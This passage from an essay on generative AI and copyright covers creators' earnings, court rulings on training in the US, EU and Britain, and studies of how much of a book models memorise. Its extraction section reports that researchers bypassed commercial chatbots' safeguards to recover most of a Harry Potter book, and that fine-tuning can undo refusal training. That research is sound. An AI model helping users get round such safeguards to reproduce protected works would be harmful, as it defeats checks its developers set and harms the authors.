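There is less evidence on paid commissions. Goldberg and Lam cite early before-and-after studies of jobs in which the effects were largest for easily automated writing and coding work. A freelancer who writes product descriptions is more exposed than a novelist because the client wants usable text and rarely cares who wrote it.

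*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) compares, from 2017 to 2024, US artistic occupations that were more and less exposed to language models. It reports little sign that exposure had reduced earnings through 2023, and mixed evidence on employment.

This is somewhat reassuring about the first year after ChatGPT, but much less so about 2026. The exposure index is also based on language models, so it may miss illustrators who compete with image generators. An occupation's average can stay level even while commissions move from beginners to people with established clients.

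### Photographers who held work back

Lost sales are one reason for creators to publish less. Some also object to AI companies training on their work, and they can respond by keeping it off the web.

In August 2020 Unsplash, a site where photographers share pictures for anyone to use, released a dataset of 25,000 nature photographs that developers could use to train commercial AI. Contributors were not paid and could opt out only by deleting their pictures or accounts. In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) compared the 8,298 contributors with a picture in the dataset with 3,754 whose pictures qualified but were left out. The dataset consisted of the first 25,000 matches from Unsplash's database, in no deliberate order, so inclusion depended largely on luck.

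Contributors whose pictures were in the dataset had uploaded an average of 2.9 pictures a month before its release. Afterward they uploaded 1.1 fewer a month than the comparison group's trend would predict, a fall of 38%. Photographers with professional equipment cut back more than amateurs, and so did those who advertised themselves for hire. The fall was 22% for people with one picture in the dataset and 45% for people with several. The overall fall grew from 34% to 49% after August 2022, when the free image generator Stable Diffusion came out and AI art was suddenly in the news.

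The photographers do not seem to have taken fewer pictures, but many apparently stopped giving them away. Peukert and colleagues found Instagram records for 1,084 contributors, and their posting there did not change. Included contributors were three times as likely to join Unsplash's later subscription programme, which pays photographers and forbids AI training on their pictures.

One weakness of the comparison is that people with more pictures on the site were more likely to have one in the dataset, and the included group had been uploading about three times as much as the other. Very active contributors often slow down eventually, so the included group might have done so even without the release. Upload rates had been fairly level for 18 months before the release, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Contributors' awareness of the dataset is also inferred, mainly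 from Unsplash's announcements on its blog and in its newsletter.

Peukert and colleagues estimate that the flow of new pictures to Unsplash would have fallen by 39% if the site had opened its whole catalogue to commercial AI, assuming all photographers reacted as the included ones did. The effect is harder to predict when developers train on most of the public web, because a photographer then gains less by moving to another site.

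Research on other sites has found similar effects. Peukert and colleagues cite a study by Lin in which contributors to the art site DeviantArt published 22% less after the site introduced its own image generator. These artists were reacting to a new competitor as well as to AI training, so the drop cannot be attributed to training alone. Still, creators who think they have lost control of their work seem to share less of it. Under the incentive theory, this is a loss even if they create as much as before, because the public gets to see and use less of their work.

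### Who gained and who lost

Some AI books have sold very well. Chakrabarty and colleagues found one pen name whose eight AI books took in $1.7 million within a year, and a single novel that took in $643,000, both before Amazon's commission. Most pen names that adopted AI had no such success. Of 824 that released a book with more than 25% AI text, only 311 published faster afterwards. Of the 385 that went on to release more such books, 287 published faster.

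Other producers rely on volume. The study cites a report that a romance writer known as Coral Hart released more than 200 novels in a year under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies. That is roughly 250 copies per novel, too few to pay for a year's writing but perhaps enough if each novel takes only a few hours.

Books with up to 25% AI text made up 17.1% of the sample and earned 16.2% of the revenue, so they did about as well as the average book. This does not show whether AI helped their authors, who might have earned more or less without it.

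Readers and image buyers have more choice, and the marketplaces that take a share of each sale have more to sell. But none of the novels in the July study carried a disclosure about whether it contained AI text. Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text but does not pass the information on to customers. Some readers have probably bought AI books they would have refused if they had known, and the estimate of consumer surplus counts those purchases as a benefit. Makridis (2026) argues in *Creative Work In The Age Of Generative Ai* that if audiences value human-made work, credible proof of who made it becomes economically important. Reliable labels could therefore protect some human authors' income without a change to copyright.

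The clearest losses are among people whose work buyers can easily replace, such as stock photographs and probably some genre fiction. A longer copyright term would not help them, because the drop in novelists' revenue appears in a book's first three months.

Beginners may be losing the most. The finding that AI has not displaced established authors covers only people who had published by 2022. It leaves out novelists who started in 2025 without AI and had to find their first readers when more than twice as many new books were coming out as three years earlier.

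## Whether training on protected works needs permission

A novelist who cannot stop a lawful imitation of her style may still have a claim against the developer of the model that produced it. Developers copy books to train their models, and copying is one of her exclusive rights. If the developer needs her permission, she can charge for it as long as her copyright lasts. Otherwise, she earns at most a royalty on the one copy the developer buys.

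As of November 5, 2026, US courts had not settled whether training AI on protected works needs permission (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies, William Alsup in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), but they disagreed about whether competition from AI should count against the developer. In September 2026 a federal appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Montgomery-Reeves, ruled against an AI company whose product did not generate text (*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, 2026). The European Union allows copying for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out, and a case before its highest court concerns whether this exception covers generative AI.

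### The copies a developer makes

A developer copies works at several stages and needs a licence or a legal exception for each. It first gets them by buying ebooks, scanning paper books, collecting web pages or downloading files from pirate sites. It then stores them, often for years, and cleans up the text. During training, its computers make temporary copies as they run the text through the model.

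The finished model may also be a copy if it has memorised passages. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. A week earlier, a London court ruled that an image generator's model contained no copies of the photographs used to train it. The rulings may be compatible, since only the Munich court found memorisation.

| Copy | US rulings | EU exception |
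|---|---|---|
| Scans of bought books | Fair use (*Bartz*) | Allowed unless the owner opts out |
| Pirated downloads | Infringing when kept as a library (*Bartz*); fair when made for training (*Kadrey*) | Not covered, because access must be lawful |
| Copies made during training | Fair for language models (*Bartz*, *Kadrey*); not for a rival search tool (*Thomson Reuters*) | Probably allowed unless the owner opts out |
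| Finished model | Not decided in these cases | Disputed, and may depend on memorisation |

### Bought books and pirated books

In *Bartz*, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. Later it bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the files in a central library and drew on them for training.

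Alsup judged each use separately. He found the training fair because the models learned from the books to write something different, and the authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their work. He also found it fair to scan the books Anthropic had bought, since each file replaced a paper copy and stayed inside the company. He found that keeping the pirated books was not fair, because Anthropic meant to keep them whether or not it trained on them, and he did not accept that a later fair use could excuse taking books it could have bought. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion before trial, so no appeals court reviewed his ruling on training.

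Under this approach, authors can charge for a copy of the book but not for training on it. In the earlier example of a $24.95 hardcover, the author would earn a single royalty of about $2.50, or nothing if the developer bought the copy second-hand. The developer could use the same scan to train every later model.

### Meta's search for books

Chhabria ruled two days after Alsup, in a suit against Meta over its Llama models. The thirteen authors who sued included the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz.

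Meta first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But publishers generally did not hold the training rights, which belonged to individual authors, and no organisation licensed those rights collectively. Some publishers ignored Meta, and only one proposed a price. Meanwhile, Meta downloaded Library Genesis, a "shadow library" that gives away books regardless of copyright, to test whether books improved its models. In spring 2023, after the issue reached chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on those files. It gave up on licensing once it confirmed that the site had most of the books certain publishers were offering. Meta's downloads contained at least 666 copies of the thirteen authors' books.

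Chhabria found the training highly transformative. People read the authors' books for entertainment or education, but they use Llama to edit emails, translate, write code and do many other things. Some law professors argued that training a model on a book is like a person reading it, so the purpose is the same. Chhabria replied that a model learns statistical patterns by predicting missing words, which is not how people read, and that Meta was building a tool for anyone to use rather than educating one reader.

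Meta also argued that it had taken only facts about language, such as word order and grammar, and not the authors' expression. Chhabria rejected this because word order and word choice are how authors express themselves. He contrasted Llama with Google Books, which an appeals court had found to be fair use. Google's search tool would have worked equally well on books full of gibberish, but Llama needed good writing to learn from. This helped the authors on the second factor, the nature of the work, but that factor rarely decides a case. He found that copying whole books was reasonable because a model learns more from a whole book than from part of one.

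The two judges treated piracy differently. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with their purpose, training, and so found them fair. He added that the source could still matter if the downloads had helped the shadow libraries, for example by bringing them advertising revenue, but the authors had no evidence of this. The authors also claimed that Meta had uploaded parts of books to other users while downloading, because the file-sharing software does so by default. Chhabria left that claim for later because distributing a book is a separate exclusive right.

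### Copies, licence fees and competitors

Chhabria considered the most important factor to be the fourth, the effect on the market. He identified three ways training might harm an author's market: the model could reproduce the book, the developer could avoid paying for a licence, or the model could produce books that compete with the original without copying it.

The authors who sued Meta could not show that Llama reproduced their books. Even with prompts designed to extract text from the training data, neither side's expert could get more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books. Google Books had shown users snippets totaling as much as 16% of a book, and that was still fair use. Meta had also trained Llama not to repeat its sources, so the developer of a model without such training might have a weaker defense.

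The thirteen authors relied mainly on lost licence fees. All were open to selling training rights, and Meta had been willing to buy some. But Chhabria held that these fees do not count as harm because the argument is circular. If they did, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case, since any user could have paid for permission, even a critic quoting two pages of a novel. Courts therefore ignore lost fees for transformative uses, whether or not a market for such licences exists. Alsup reached the same conclusion.

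The circularity objection is weaker when owners already sell the permission in question. In 1994 a federal appeals court held that Texaco's scientists needed licences to photocopy journal articles, partly because publishers had a working system for selling those licences. But Texaco's copies served much the same purpose as the originals. A developer can therefore avoid the lost-fee argument if the court sees training as transformative, but may not be able to if the court sees it as a cheaper way to do what the original already does. In *Thomson Reuters*, the trial judge counted the effect on a potential market for AI training data, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). He thought it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had used its data to train its own tools.

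Fair use would rarely protect anyone if lost licensing fees always counted as harm, but if they never counted, an author could spend years building a licensing business and still have no claim against a developer that declined to buy. The best evidence for authors would probably be an active market in which developers regularly pay for the same kind of book for the same purpose, because it would show that the lost sale was more than theoretical.

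### Market dilution

Chhabria thought authors had a much more promising argument in the third kind of harm, market dilution. People can use a language model to write books in a fraction of the usual time, and those books can substitute for human-written ones, as when someone buys an AI-written romance instead of a human one. He thought famous authors' books might be fairly safe, as might memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. Lesser-known biographies, gardening guides, news articles and typical romance or spy novels were more exposed. In his view, taking sales from these works reduces the incentive to write them, which is the harm copyright is meant to prevent.

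Meta objected that no court had found against a defendant on this ground. Chhabria replied that earlier cases had usually compared the original with one other work, which could not take many sales unless it was nearly a copy. A model can help produce millions of competing works. He thought courts that ignored this because it was new would be applying old cases mechanically.

Meta also cited cases in which game companies had copied a console maker's code to learn how to make compatible games, and the courts accepted the resulting competition as legitimate. Chhabria distinguished those cases because the game companies had copied the code only to reach its functional parts, which copyright does not protect. Language models, by contrast, write better because they have learned from the authors' expression.

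Alsup had taken the opposite view. He compared training a model to "training schoolchildren to write well", which could also produce an explosion of competing books. He wrote that copyright law does not protect authors from such competition. Chhabria rejected the analogy because no schoolchild can turn out countless books with almost no effort.

That reply deals well with the size of the harm, but Alsup's point was about the kind of harm. Copyright deliberately leaves ideas, genres and styles free, and a rule against dilution could give authors some indirect control over books that use only those things. But Chhabria would not let a novelist sue the person who wrote the competing book, and a human imitator or a developer that used only text that was free to use would not be liable to her. Dilution matters only when someone has copied her book and has to justify the copying, so a rule against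 it is much narrower than a right in style.

It would also compensate authors unevenly. A novelist whose book was not in the training data may lose as many sales to AI as one whose book was, but she has no copying to sue over. And a developer that has paid for licences may flood the market as freely as before. Chhabria expected that developers who lost would usually pay for permission rather than stop, and he thought they could afford it. Meta estimated that generative AI would bring it between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion in revenue over ten years.

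The theory also works less well for older books. A novel that has almost stopped selling has little market left to dilute, even if its copyright has 80 years left. If courts adopted Chhabria's reasoning, training on such a book might be fair use long before its copyright expired.

### What authors would have to prove

Chhabria still ruled for Meta because the authors had barely raised dilution. They did not mention it in their complaint, and in their later arguments they cited only an expert's brief discussion of AI books appearing on Amazon. Meta's expert had found that the release of Llama 3 had not discernibly affected the authors' sales. Meta had the burden of proving fair use, but the authors offered nothing to contradict this evidence, so Chhabria decided the fourth factor in Meta's favor.

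Meta's evidence was not very strong, since it covered only the period shortly after the release. But the authors' evidence did not show that Llama, rather than another model, could write such books, or that the books competed with a comic memoir or a collection of short stories. It also did not show how many sales the human authors had lost, or how much of the loss came from training on copyrighted books.

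The last gap may be the hardest to fill, because the proper comparison is with a world where language models exist but weren't trained on copyrighted books. Suppose AI imitations cost the novel in the earlier example $2,000 of its $10,000 yearly income. If models trained only on free text would have cost it $1,500, the copying caused the other $500 of the loss. Chhabria expected models trained without copyrighted books to be considerably worse at writing, in which case the copying would account for more of the loss. As those models improve, authors can attribute less of their losses to the copying.

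Later research helps with some of these questions. The fall in launch revenue that Chakrabarty and colleagues found is relevant to lost sales, but they did not trace the AI books to any particular developer. The 50-author experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the copying, because fine-tuning on the authors' books changed which passages trained writers preferred. But fine-tuning on one author's books is a much more targeted use than training a general model on millions of books, so this evidence would be strongest against someone who had built a model to imitate a particular novelist.

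*Kadrey* was not a class action, so it binds only the thirteen authors who sued, and Chhabria wrote that it does not establish that Meta's training was lawful. He thought companies would need permission in many circumstances, though training for a non-profit purpose such as medical research might be fair despite some dilution. His remarks about dilution did not decide the case, and other judges are free to reject them.

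### The Copyright Office's view

In May 2025, a month before these rulings, the US Copyright Office released a report on generative AI training. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. The Office considered training for research or analysis likely to be fair when the outputs do not substitute for the originals. It considered commercial use of huge numbers of works to produce competing material least likely to be fair, especially when the developer obtained the works illegally.

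The Office agrees with Chhabria that dilution can count as market harm, though it acknowledges that the question is new. Unlike both judges, it would also count lost licence fees where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. In its view, knowingly using pirated works weighs against the developer but does not settle the case. The Office also thinks that a model's parameters can themselves infringe copyright if the model has memorised protected works.

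The report does not bind courts, which can adopt its reasoning or ignore it, so developers and authors cannot treat it as a rule. The Office issued it as a "pre-publication version", and President Donald Trump dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the next day.

### A rival built from Westlaw's summaries

*Thomson Reuters* was the first US appeals court ruling on AI training, but the AI was a search engine that wrote no text of its own. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, let lawyers ask legal questions in plain language, and its software returned passages from a collection of about ten million judicial opinions, which are free of copyright.

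To train the software, Ross needed examples of questions with good and bad answers. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law in opinions that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. The "great" passages were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves, writing for three judges, upheld the trial court's finding that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

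Ross argued that the headnotes followed the opinions too closely to be original. The court disagreed because the editors had to choose which legal issue to cover, how much of the facts and reasoning to include, and how to describe the point, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), the non-profit Authors Alliance objects that this reasoning misapplies the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, because protecting the words would then protect the idea. The objection has some force for a one-sentence statement of law but little for a novel, which an author could write in many ways.

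On fair use, Ross pointed out that its customers never saw the headnotes. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the court accepted that training was "arguably" a slightly different use, but looked at what the training was for. Westlaw used headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a service that did the same. That made the use "minimally transformative, at best".

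Ross had also advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched. This decided the fourth factor, because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's market. The court also rejected the comparison with the game companies, which had needed to copy code to make compatible products. Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions, but it used headnotes because that was quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. Ross had taken only a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but this didn't help its case because each headnote is a complete work.

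The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's AI did not generate new expression. Copyright lawyers still expect other parties to test its reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks the court's fair use analysis should worry generative AI companies (Madigan 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*).

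How much developers should worry depends on the product. A general chatbot does many things that a novel does not, so its developer can still argue that its purpose differs. A company that fine-tunes a model on a romance writer's books to sell romances looks much more like Ross, because it uses the books to make something for the same readers, and the training step changes little. The remark about ease could also affect general models. Developers can train useful models on text that is free to use, so they may have to show that copyrighted books are necessary and not merely convenient.

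The ruling binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Most of the large lawsuits against AI developers are in California and New York, where judges can consider the ruling but need not follow it.

### Fifty-six outside briefs

The largest pending test is the OpenAI litigation in New York, which combines lawsuits from several federal districts against OpenAI and Microsoft. The plaintiffs include the *New York Times*, the digital publisher Ziff Davis, the Authors Guild, and novelists such as George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult. The book authors want to sue on behalf of a class of rights holders, but the court has not yet certified the class. If it does, a ruling could affect far more people than *Kadrey* did, and billions of dollars could be at stake.

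By November 2026, groups that are not parties to the OpenAI copyright litigation had filed 56 amicus briefs advising the court. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and eight for neither side. At least 44 discuss market dilution, and only the market for licences drew more comment. Kang works for Authors Alliance, which filed one of the briefs against the dilution theory.

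The Association of American Publishers argued that publishers could lose revenue and visibility to large numbers of AI books built on their works. Unions in the creative industries quoted an early OpenAI employee, who had predicted that genre novelists would worry more about losing Amazon sales to the company's models as the models improved. The prediction helps the plaintiffs because it suggests that people at OpenAI foresaw the competition, but it does not show how much of that competition came from copying the plaintiffs' books.

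On the other side, Authors Alliance called dilution "ordinary competition". It argued that the fourth factor covers uses that substitute for an author's protected expression, not new works that compete for the same readers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave the example of readers who buy AI-assisted romances instead of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels. It argued that copyright gives Quinn no right to keep those romances off the market if they copy nothing from her.

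The Foundation is right that Quinn could not ban the romances, but she could still object that a developer copied her novels to build the tool that generated them. The two sides disagree about whether the court should consider the competing romances when it decides whether to excuse the copying. The statute refers broadly to the effect of the use on the "potential market for or value of" the work, which helps Quinn. Supreme Court precedent limits the relevant harm to substitution, and both sides argue that this limit supports them.

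Authors Alliance also warned that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". For example, a historian who copies many articles for research and then writes a competing book might face a dilution claim. But under Chhabria's reasoning, a single competing work would rarely take enough sales to outweigh a transformative purpose. Someone threatened with a lawsuit might still pay for a licence rather than rely on that argument.

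The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, supported the news publishers on different grounds, arguing that unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem.

Several other cases remain open, including music publishers' suit against Anthropic over song lyrics. Whoever loses in New York is likely to appeal to the court that decided Texaco and Google Books. If appeals courts then disagreed about dilution, the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to decide the question.

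### The European exception

The EU's exception comes from a 2019 directive, which requires member states to allow copying for text and data mining. It defines such mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to produce information such as patterns, trends and correlations. The developer must have lawful access to the works and may keep its copies only for as long as the mining requires. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions have a separate exception for scientific research, which owners can't opt out of.

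Under the general exception, the owner can reserve the right to mine a work. The directive gives machine-readable means, such as an instruction in a website's code, as an appropriate way to do this for online material. A developer needs a licence to use a reserved work, so a European novelist can charge for training only if she has opted out.

The opt-out is hard to use. A novelist can put a notice on her own website, but her text may also appear on a bookseller's page, in a library's database or in somebody's long quotation. Opting out in 2026 does not remove her book from a model that a developer trained in 2024. Courts have also disagreed about what counts as machine-readable. In a case about a dataset of image links used for AI training, a Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that a sentence in ordinary English might be enough, because software could now understand it. The appeals court took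 a stricter view in December 2025, at least for copying done in 2021, when software was less capable.

US websites often use similar instructions, but ignoring them does not necessarily break US law. In the OpenAI litigation, the court dismissed a claim by Ziff Davis that OpenAI had unlawfully bypassed such instructions. Kang reports that the court held the instructions were merely requests and did not effectively control access.

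European authors' groups have argued that the exception should not cover generative AI, because legislators adopted it before ChatGPT existed, mainly with research and data analysis in mind, and because a model that writes novels does more than report patterns. Developers reply that training consists of finding patterns in text. They can also cite the EU's 2024 AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting the opt-out. That requirement would make little sense if the exception did not apply to them.

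### *Like Company v Google*

In the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice, a Hungarian court referred questions about both AI training and a chatbot's summary of a news article. The article, on a Hungarian news site owned by Like Company, reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Like Company sued after Google's Gemini chatbot gave a detailed summary to a user who asked about the article.

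Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his advice on November 3, 2026, in Szpunar (2026), *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*. He considered the questions about training to be hypothetical, and therefore inadmissible, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He answered them anyway to assist the Court, but called some of his views on them provisional.

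In Szpunar's view, training involves copying, so developers need an exception. The Berne Convention limits exceptions through a "three-step test", which EU law repeats. He found that this test does not require a narrower reading of the data-mining exception. He treated training as a special case and found that it neither conflicts with normal exploitation nor unreasonably prejudices owners.

Normal exploitation means the ways owners ordinarily earn money from a work. Training does not stop a publisher from selling a novel or licensing a film, but it could cost the publisher training fees, much as in the American argument over lost licence fees. The opt-out makes the conflict less serious in Europe, because owners can reserve the rights they want to sell. That argument is more convincing for a large publisher with technical staff than for a retired novelist who has never heard of the exception.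 The opt-out also does little about dilution, because an author who withholds her own books can still face competition from a model trained on everyone else's.

Szpunar thought the part of the case that the Court needs to decide concerns the chatbot's answers. When a user asks a question, Gemini can look up web pages and base its reply on them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. He considered this an online use of the article, which a special EU right for press publishers can cover. Google might make technical copies in the process, and whether these need permission depends on the circumstances. The Court must also consider whether the answer itself reproduces the article and makes it available to the public, whether Google is responsible for that, and whether publishers have implicitly agreed to the use by putting articles online.

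These questions matter more to newspapers than to novelists. A reader with a good summary of a news story may never visit the site, whereas few people would accept a summary in place of a novel. The press publishers' right lasts only two years, but news loses its value so quickly that publishers probably earn most of a story's income in that time. A chatbot that summarises a story on the day it appears takes some of that income when the story is worth most.

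Advocates general advise the Court but do not bind it. The Court often follows their advice and normally gives judgment some months after the opinion. If it agrees that the training questions are inadmissible, it may say nothing about training, and Szpunar's provisional views would remain only persuasive.

### Training in another country

The London ruling mentioned earlier shows how a developer can avoid the question of permission by training outside Britain. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in the English High Court over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Britain's exception for text and data analysis covers only non-commercial research, so training a commercial model there would normally need permission. But Getty dropped its training claim during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain.

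Getty then relied on a rule against importing infringing copies. In November 2025, Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible object such as a model could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy of the work. Stable Diffusion's parameters did not store Getty's photographs, so she rejected the claim. She found limited trademark infringement because some versions of the model had produced images with Getty's watermarks. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point.

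If her reading stands, a developer can train abroad under a more lenient law and offer the model in Britain without paying British photographers, provided the model has not stored their pictures. The EU has tried to close this gap with a recital to the AI Act, which says that developers selling general-purpose models in the EU should respect the EU's opt-out wherever they train. A recital explains a law's purpose but does not create a duty by itself. Szpunar also considered whether EU copyright applies to training outside the EU. If it doesn't, a European author who opts out may still have her book used to train an American model, and her claim to payment would depend on US fair use.

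## When an AI's output copies a protected work or character

A model's output may infringe copyright even if training the model was lawful. If a chatbot prints a song's lyrics or an image generator draws Darth Vader, the copyright owner can sue over that output separately. Copied output can also weaken a developer's defence of the training. The authors who lost to Anthropic and Meta in 2025 had not shown that the models gave users substantial copies of their books.

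### How a model comes to repeat a book

Most of what a model learns from a book is too general to reproduce any page of it. But if a passage appears many times in the training data, the model may learn to predict every word in order. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports that Phi 4 could complete Bible verses and part of a Barack Obama speech, although its developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. The likely reason is that many websites carry these texts. Larger models generally memorise more. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicate text before training.

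A model may reproduce memorised text only when given the right prompt. An opening passage helps, and a longer one helps more. With prompts of about 37 words from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Cooper and colleagues could recover 12.5% of the book from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. With prompts 16 times as long, they could recover nearly 80%, though only in short pieces.

Fine-tuning can also lead a model to reproduce memorised text. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for long passages of copyrighted books, but later fine-tuning can undo some of that training.

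### How much of a book comes back

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 openly available models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, or about 75 words. They gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

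P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the model gives each correct token a 90% chance, the probability P of reproducing the whole passage is about 0.5%, or roughly one in 200 attempts. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if P was at least 0.1%. Even that low probability is strong evidence of memorisation, because ordinary prose is very hard to predict word for word. In books published after the models' training, only copyright notices and popular quotations met the threshold.

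The table shows how much of a book lies in passages that the model would reproduce with at least the given probability.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 91% | 75% | 43% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25% | 15% | 4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
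| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Most books were more like *Sandman Slim*. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, had memorised less than 2% of each. But it had memorised *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that the researchers regenerated almost the entire book from its first few words.

*Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. The same model had memorised most of a book by another plaintiff, Ta-Nehisi Coates. Cooper and colleagues argue that such differences make memorisation a poor basis for a class action, because each author would need separate proof.

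Commercial chatbots have safeguards that these open models lacked. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. These are their results for the same *Harry Potter* book.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of generating the text | Researchers had to bypass safeguards |
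|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them by risk. Most tests on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Claude also produced nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. The book is in US copyright until the end of 2044 but has been free to use in Germany since 2021, so the same output could infringe copyright in the US but be lawful in Germany.

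### A dispute over fine-tuning

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned three models to turn plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of copyrighted books they had not been fine-tuned on. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels also reproduced text by other authors, including one passage of more than 460 words.

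That figure counts any run of five matching words and combines 100 attempts at each excerpt. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that short phrases can match by chance and that a detailed summary can supply the words. The matches are also scattered through invented text, so a reader would need the original book to find them and put them in order. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o tests alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 a book.

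In a revised version of the study, which tested authors other than the one used for fine-tuning, 77% of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Matches covered 49% of a book on average, so these long runs made up about 3% of it. But long runs made up 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* with GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues have good evidence that fine-tuning can release long passages from some popular books, but not that it releases most of a typical book.

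Even occasional copying could cause trouble for someone who fine-tunes a model to imitate a novelist's style and unknowingly publishes some of her sentences. The researchers in the 50-author experiment checked for copied sentences, but many ordinary users won't.

### When the output infringes

The test for infringement is substantial similarity, whether a human or an AI produced the work. A user who didn't know that the model had copied something can still be liable, although innocence may reduce the damages.

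The amount of copied text that proves memorisation is not a legal threshold. Thirty-seven words are about 0.05% of the first *Harry Potter* book but could be a song's whole chorus, so songwriters have a stronger claim than novelists when an output copies a short passage.

Copyright can protect a character apart from any particular text or picture, so a new image of Darth Vader on a bicycle may infringe even if it matches no frame of any film. In a 2015 case about replicas of the Batmobile, the Ninth Circuit protected characters that have physical as well as conceptual qualities, are recognisable wherever they appear, and are especially distinctive. A wise old wizard with a beard would not qualify without more distinctive traits.

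The copyright owner also controls derivative works, so an AI-written sequel to a recent novel can infringe without copying any of its sentences if it takes enough of the characters and plot.

### *Warhol* and the limits of a new meaning

Someone who makes an unlicensed adaptation may argue that it is transformative and therefore fair. The Supreme Court narrowed that argument in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to use her portrait of the musician Prince as the basis for one illustration by Andy Warhol. Warhol made 15 more works from the portrait. After Prince died in 2016, *Vanity Fair*'s publisher paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put one of them on a magazine cover and paid Goldsmith nothing.

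The foundation argued that Warhol had given the portrait a new meaning by turning a vulnerable man into an impersonal icon. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the first fair use factor still favoured Goldsmith, because both pictures served as portraits of Prince for magazines and the foundation's use was commercial. Adaptations usually add new meaning, so if that alone made them fair, film studios could adapt novels without paying the novelists.

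The Court ruled only on the licence for the cover, not on Warhol's making of the pictures, so other uses could still be fair use. A parody, for example, has a reason to borrow from the work it mocks. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the majority undervalued what Warhol had added and would make it harder for artists to build on earlier work.

By this reasoning, a watercolour style does little to help someone who sells AI-made posters of Darth Vader claim fair use, because Disney sells and licenses posters too. A picture that uses Vader to mock Disney would have a better defence. A user can ask for either with a similar prompt, so the AI provider often can't tell from the image alone whether the use will be fair.

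### The studios against Midjourney

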